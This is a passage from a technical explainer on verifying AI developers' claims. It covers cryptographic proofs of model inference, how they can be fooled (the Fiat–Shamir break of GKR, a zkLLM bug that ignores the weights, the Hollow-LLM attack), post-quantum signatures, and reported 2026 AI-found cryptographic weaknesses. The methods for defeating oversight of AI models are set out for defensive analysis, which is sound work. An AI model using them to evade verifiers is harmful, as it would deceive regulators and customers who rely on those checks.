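Soundness is a theoretical property of a proof system, and it usually depends on an assumption about hash functions. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a standard system that combines GKR, the layer-by-layer method described earlier, with Fiat–Shamir, which computes the Verifier's challenges with a hash.

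In the sumcheck example, a false total could pass the check only if the random challenge happened to be the one point where the false line met the true one. But the hash function that produces the challenge is itself a calculation. The three researchers designed a larger calculation that computes the hash as one of its steps, then uses the resulting challenge to set its output so that the false claim and the true one agree at that point.

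Cryptographers had known since the 1990s that Fiat–Shamir could fail, but their examples were artificial protocols designed to break. This attack worked on a popular protocol, whatever hash function it used. The researchers also showed that for any program, someone can write a second program that gives the same outputs but lets its author prove a false output, and a regulator who tested the second program thoroughly would find nothing wrong with it.

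The result matters for AI because, as Xia and colleagues note, most provers that can handle large language models belong to the same family. The simplest repair is to use a hash that the proved calculation is too limited to compute. This blocks the known attack, but others may exist. A regulator could instead send its own random challenges, which avoids the hash, but the proof would then convince only the regulator. The practical form of the attack needs a program that the cheat has designed, so the Verifier should write or approve the program.

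A proof can also be valid for a program that has a bug. In 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the circuit. The security company Trail of Bits then reported that it had forged a proof of an even better circuit by exploiting bugs in the program Google used to check the circuit. The proof system had correctly shown that the program ran and accepted the circuit. Google corrected the program, and the forgery didn't show that Google's original claim was false.

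Research code for AI proofs has similar gaps. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, a proof still passed after they changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. The developer in the example could have used such a proof to pass off any model of the right shape as the March model.

Even correct code may prove less than the customer assumes. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of inference and changed the accompanying information in six ways, such as which request the score belonged to and which version of the model produced it. The proof remained valid every time. Their own system includes these details in what the Verifier checks, and it rejected every substitution they tried. Producing a complete proof took 50 to 206 seconds for reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and an auditor could check it in about two to five seconds.

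Xia and colleagues also describe the Hollow-LLM attack, published in 2026. A provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. A proof of inference still passes because the provider did run the committed weights, but a customer who was promised a large model would be cheated. The regulator in the example has some protection, because the tester examined the committed weights in March and a hollow model would have scored poorly.

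### What would settle it

For inference, the most useful test would be for outside researchers to repeat Attestable's result on a frontier-sized mixture-of-experts model, using long texts and hidden weights, and to measure how much the 8-bit format changes the answers. If speeds like Attestable's hold for larger models, Ansari's estimate of five to ten years for such proofs is probably too pessimistic.

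For training, the first milestone is the small proof of backpropagation, with results that match the GPU's bit for bit. If that works, someone should prove a full training step for a model with billions of weights, using real taps and recording the total cost. The test should include a mixture-of-experts model and some reinforcement learning, since a scheme that works only for the simplest training method would miss much of what frontier developers do.

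Neither test would provide much evidence of soundness, because an honest demonstration only shows that true statements pass. Testing soundness would require giving skilled attackers the complete code, including the checking program, and offering a large reward for any false proof the program accepts. The attackers should be allowed to choose the model and the private description of the training procedure, as a cheating developer could.

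An agreement wouldn't have to wait for the results. In Cankaya's design, the sealed facility and the proofs that might replace it would both check random samples of the same committed records. If the parties chose hash functions that the proofs could handle, they could start with the facility and switch to the proofs later.

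## Will the signatures and hashes stay secure?

Tests of chips and proof programs would not show whether the underlying mathematics will stay secure. Almost every check described so far ends with verifying a signature or comparing two hashes. A developer who could forge the chipmaker's signature could get any software through secure boot, certify chips that don't exist, and have them attest to whatever it liked. If the tester's key used the same kind of signature, the developer could forge test results too, so safeguards that look independent would all fail together.

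Such a developer could calculate the chipmaker's private root key from its public key on a computer anywhere, without opening a server, so the data centre's seals and cameras would show nothing unusual. The physical attacks of 2025, by contrast, took keys from one machine at a time.

### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA. The tester's toy key from earlier, 3233, shows how it works:

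1. Pick a number, say 3, and take its powers mod 3233. The remainders repeat every 260 steps, so 3^260 leaves 1.
2. Halve the exponent. 3^130 leaves 794, so 794² also leaves 1, and 794² − 1 = 793 × 795 is a multiple of 3233.
3. Neither 793 nor 795 is itself a multiple of 3233, so each must share a factor with it. The factors are 61 and 53, the tester's secret primes.

Some starting numbers don't work, so the attacker may have to try another. Only the first step, finding how often the remainders repeat, is hard. No known method lets an ordinary computer do this for a number with 617 digits. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the exponents at once and make the wrong answers cancel out.

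Elliptic-curve signatures fail in a similar way. The public key is P = kG, where k is the private key, so the point aG + bP stays the same if a goes up by k and b goes down by 1. Shor's algorithm finds this repetition, which reveals k. Longer keys don't help much, because the attacker's work grows slowly with key length. Quantum computers powerful enough for this don't exist yet, but Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, thinks they are coming sooner than people expected.

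Hashes have no such repetition to exploit. The best general quantum attack on them is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps. It would cut the work of finding a SHA-256 preimage from 2^256 steps to 2^128. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about 10^22 years. Because the steps must run in sequence, a million quantum computers sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner.

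A Verifier who distrusts the Prover mainly needs collision resistance. The best known quantum method would find a SHA-256 collision in about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, but it would need a quantum-readable memory with about 2^85 entries, so the speedup may never be usable. Governments that want a wider margin can use a longer hash. The US National Security Agency (NSA) requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for national security systems, according to a presentation by Stern (2026).

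### Signatures made from hashes

Since hashes hold up so well, one replacement for RSA uses nothing else. Leslie Lamport described the basic method in 1979. Suppose the tester wants to sign a single bit, 1 for "pass" or 0 for "fail":

1. It picks two secret strings, here "hello" for a fail and "Hello" for a pass. (Real ones would be random and 32 bytes long.)
2. It publishes their SHA-256 hashes, which begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. These are the public key.
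3. To sign a pass, it reveals "Hello".
4. Anyone can hash "Hello" and see that it matches the second published hash.

To turn the pass into a fail, a forger would have to find an input that produces the first hash. To sign a whole report, the tester hashes it and signs each of the digest's 256 bits with a separate pair of secrets. The public key is then 16,384 bytes and the signature is 8,192 bytes.

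Each key can safely sign only one report. The digests of two reports differ in about 128 places, so a tester who signs both reports with the same key reveals both secrets in each of those places. After five reports, only about 16 places still have an unrevealed secret, and a forger could find a false report whose digest matches the signed ones in those places after about 65,000 tries.

LMS, a standard scheme, lets the tester sign many reports by putting many one-time public keys in a Merkle tree and publishing the root. A tree with 20 levels is enough for about a million reports. The tester must keep a reliable record of which keys it has used, and restoring an old backup could make it reuse one. SLH-DSA, which NIST approved in 2024, needs no such record because it picks keys at random from so many that dangerous reuse is extremely unlikely. Its signatures are larger than those of LMS and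 take much longer to make.

### Lattice signatures

The other main replacement, ML-DSA, relies on equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 3, and the exact equations are 7x + 5y = 43 and 4x + 3y = 25. Anyone can solve these to get x = 3 × 43 − 5 × 25 = 4. If the totals are each off by one, at 44 and 24, the same method gives x = 12, because solving the equations multiplies the errors. With two unknowns, an attacker can try every pair of small numbers, but the smallest version of ML-DSA has about a thousand unknowns. Finding the small numbers that nearly fit is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

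An ML-DSA signature uses the same three steps as Schnorr's proof. The signer commits to random numbers, gets a challenge from a hash, and replies with a combination of the random numbers and the secret. The Verifier also checks that the numbers in the reply are small, because otherwise a forger could find a reply with ordinary algebra.

Cloudflare compared the sizes and speeds of the various schemes in June 2026. Times here are multiples of ML-DSA-44's.

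| Scheme | Security depends on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 32 | 64 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | 272 | 256 | 80 | 0.4 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 | 1 |
| LMS (20 levels) | Hashes | 48 | 1,112 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hashes | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 | 40 |

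Signature sizes would hardly matter to a data centre. If 10,000 chips each signed a report every hour with ML-DSA-44, the signatures would total about 24 MB an hour. Signing speed matters more for location checks, where every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. If an ML-DSA-44 signature took a tenth of a millisecond, an SLH-DSA-128s one would take 1.4 seconds, which would make the check useless.

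### The lattice attack of November 2026

ML-DSA keeps its keys fairly short by building its equations in a regular pattern from blocks of 256 numbers. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, and some have long worried that the pattern might help an attacker. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased Claude model found. One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

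Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with several of the 21 cryptographers who later formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need much less work and are already impractical. The new attack gains its advantage as the blocks get bigger, but ML-DSA keeps every block at 256 numbers and reaches higher security levels by adding more blocks. The attack therefore does not break ML-DSA or ML-KEM, the related standard for agreeing on encryption keys.

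The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but nobody knows whether improvements will reach the sizes in use. Anthropic still counts both standards among the strongest available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which have larger keys. In July, Anthropic had also reported an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

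An unsalted hash doesn't reliably hide text that can be guessed. In the days before publication, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted an unsalted hash of the main paper's title. Someone had worked out the title by the next morning, according to thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director gave a more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

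OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so software patches can't fix them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

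Britain's response was calmer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery "valid" and said it related to algorithms in current use, CNA reported. He thought Britain's existing timetable was sufficient. The NCSC asked organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most urgent work by the start of 2031.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also wants to re-examine how long the older algorithms will stay safe, and plans a faster timetable for retiring them, although it has set no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly endorsed the government's advice. (Biometric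 Update lists Meta as a ninth signatory.)

No government or company has officially named the affected algorithms. It is also not public how much computing the attacks would take, whether they need a quantum computer, or exactly when the companies found them. The companies' advice to move to standards based on different mathematics suggests that the trouble lies in the older public-key schemes, which mostly means RSA and elliptic curves. There are hints beyond that, but they are weak:

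- Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to thezvi.
- The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). This may mean that the agency is less worried about large RSA keys, but it could also be routine advice.

According to Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026), Axios reported that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the Trump administration had asked them to pause the work. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, OpenAI and Anthropic argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

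The secrecy is itself a problem for a Verifier, because the American government and two American developers know more about the weakness than a foreign Verifier does, and those developers are among the parties that an AI agreement would check. A cautious Verifier should probably no longer assume that elliptic-curve signatures will stay safe until quantum computers arrive, although no public evidence shows that anyone can forge one today.

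### Migration dates

The official American timetable predates these discoveries. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 in June 2026, and NIST published its final transition report, IR 8547, in October, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, give the main dates:

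| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 31 December 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems must use quantum-resistant methods to agree on encryption keys |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems must use quantum-resistant signatures |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the older public-key algorithms, so users continue at their own risk |
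| After 2035 | NIST disallows them |

The deprecation covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Encryption takes priority over signatures because spies can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later, whereas a signature forged in 2035 does no harm in 2026. For example, if the developer in the secret test described earlier sent its weights to the test machine under elliptic-curve encryption in March, anyone who recorded the traffic might be able to read the weights years later.

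These rules cover federal systems, so they don't bind private AI developers. They may still change the chips those developers use, because a chipmaker that wants to sell to the US government has to support the new algorithms in at least some of its products.

### Code that nobody can change

A web browser can switch to a new signature scheme with a software update, but an AI chip may be unable to. If the start-up code in its read-only memory can check only RSA signatures, the manufacturer can't add support for ML-DSA later. Adding an ML-DSA check to the second stage of start-up wouldn't help, because someone who could forge RSA signatures could replace that stage. The length of the new keys is less of a problem, because the chip permanently stores only the hash of a key.

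The NSA gave a similar warning on 2 December. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the agency said that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's lifetime, and that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacement. It also wants new systems to have spare memory and processing power for later algorithms, MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports. The agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't change at once. This is sound advice against outside attackers, but in AI verification the attacker may own the building that houses the hardware.

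The key that signs attestation reports is easier to replace if the chip also contains a unique secret that isn't tied to one signature scheme. New firmware could derive an ML-DSA key from that secret and sign the new public key with the old key. The manufacturer would have to do this before anyone could forge the old key's signatures, because after that a Verifier couldn't tell a real chip's new key from an invented one without inspecting the chip.

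Much of the hardware that supports attestation still depends on elliptic-curve signatures. Intel's confidential computing has signed its reports with ECDSA on the P-256 curve, and AMD's server processors and NVIDIA's H100 have used the larger P-384 curve. A large quantum computer would break both. Open-source roots of trust are further ahead in adopting post-quantum signatures. OpenTitan's boot code can require an SLH-DSA signature in addition to an elliptic-curve one. Version 2 of Caliptra, a project founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, checks firmware for both an elliptic-curve signature and an LMS or ML-DSA signature. It can also sign attestation reports with ML-DSA.

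A buyer still has to find out whether an AI chip contains one of these designs and whether the manufacturer switched the new checks on. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* gives an example from network equipment. Cisco signs the software for some of its switches with both RSA and ML-DSA, but the older switches check only the RSA signature. The article suggests that buyers ask for a demonstration that the device accepts a properly signed update and rejects one that carries only the retired signature. A Verifier could demand the same test on AI chips drawn at random from the Prover's data centre.

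### Keeping old records valid

A break in signatures would not affect the March hash. If the regulator wrote down the 32 bytes in March 2026, the developer still couldn't find another model in 2035 that matches them. But the tester's signed statement would lose its value as evidence, because a forger could write a new one and date it March 2026.

As with a stolen key, the remedy is an independent record of the date, made while the old signature is still secure. The tester hashes the statement together with its signature and certificates, then either enters the hash in a public log whose roots several parties keep or has a timestamping service sign the hash and the date with a post-quantum scheme.

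Adding timestamps takes little work, since one Merkle root can cover every record the tester has ever signed. They must be added before anyone finds a break, but that deadline is hard to know because the first party to find one may keep it secret. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so it makes sense to add timestamps now.

Replacing a hash function takes more work. If SHA-256 began to weaken, the tester would have to hash the 810 GB of weights again with a different function. Hashing the old 32-byte hash wouldn't be enough, because two models with the same SHA-256 hash would also get the same new hash. Someone therefore has to keep the weights for as long as the record matters.

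### Which zero-knowledge proofs would survive

Many proof systems commit to hidden values with elliptic curves, and an attacker who can solve for the private key k can also cheat on these commitments. Using the small numbers from Schnorr's protocol, a developer commits to a score m by picking a random r and publishing 2^m × 13^r mod 23. For a score of 3 and r = 2, this is 8 × 8 = 64, which is 18 mod 23. The commitment is binding only if the developer doesn't know that 13 is 2^7 mod 23. A developer who knows this can work out that a score of 9 with r = 9 also gives 6 × 3 = 18, and can then open the same commitment to a score of 9.

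In the running example, the developer could commit to the March weights and later prove answers from different ones. Proof systems with a trusted setup, such as Groth16, would also fail, because an attacker could calculate the destroyed setup secret from the public parameters. The proofs would often still hide the weights, since commitments like the one above reveal nothing about the score, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But the proofs would no longer be sound, so a regulator should stop accepting new ones. Old proofs with a reliable timestamp would remain good evidence.

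STARKs and other proof systems built only on hashes don't have this weakness. Some zero-knowledge virtual machines wrap such a proof in a Groth16 proof to make it shorter, but Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so the weakness returns. Regulators should ask for the unwrapped proof and accept the extra length.

After the lattice results, The Block reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants new mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup, even though the attack didn't affect some alternatives. Hashes alone can't replace lattices for this kind of computing.

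### Using two schemes together

A post-quantum scheme can also fail. SIKE, a candidate for encryption, reached a late stage of NIST's competition before researchers broke it. Cloudflare notes that experts already had doubts about SIKE, which is why NIST hadn't standardised it. Still, AI models are now finding mathematical results quickly, and a chip made in 2027 may have to resist any attacks they find over the next decade.

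The review group therefore recommends hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems that let their owners replace each scheme quickly. In a hybrid signature, the manufacturer signs each release with two schemes and the chip runs it only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. If each scheme had a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because the same AI models will be used to look for attacks on both. A chip that accepts either signature is less secure than one with a single scheme, because a forger has to break only the weaker of the two.

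Pairing ML-DSA with an elliptic curve scheme protects against a sudden flaw in ML-DSA, but only while elliptic curves remain unbroken, which December's announcements make hard to rely on. For firmware, pairing ML-DSA with a hash-based scheme is better. An ML-DSA-44 signature and an SLH-DSA-128s signature together take up 10,276 bytes, which is small next to a firmware file, and slow signing hardly matters for a few releases a year. The code that checks the hash-based signature could sit in read-only memory and approve replacements for everything above it. Attestation reports need faster signatures, so the chip could sign each report with ML-DSA and use a hash-based signature for the certificate behind it, though a break of ML-DSA would still let an attacker forge reports.

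Using two schemes also helps when the parties distrust each other's standards. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had promoted a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard, as Freedom Bunker recounts. The Chinese government may therefore suspect any algorithm the NSA recommends, and Americans may suspect a Chinese one. If each side chose one of the two schemes, neither would have to trust the other's choice. But either side could then hold up an urgent security fix, as with any veto over software.
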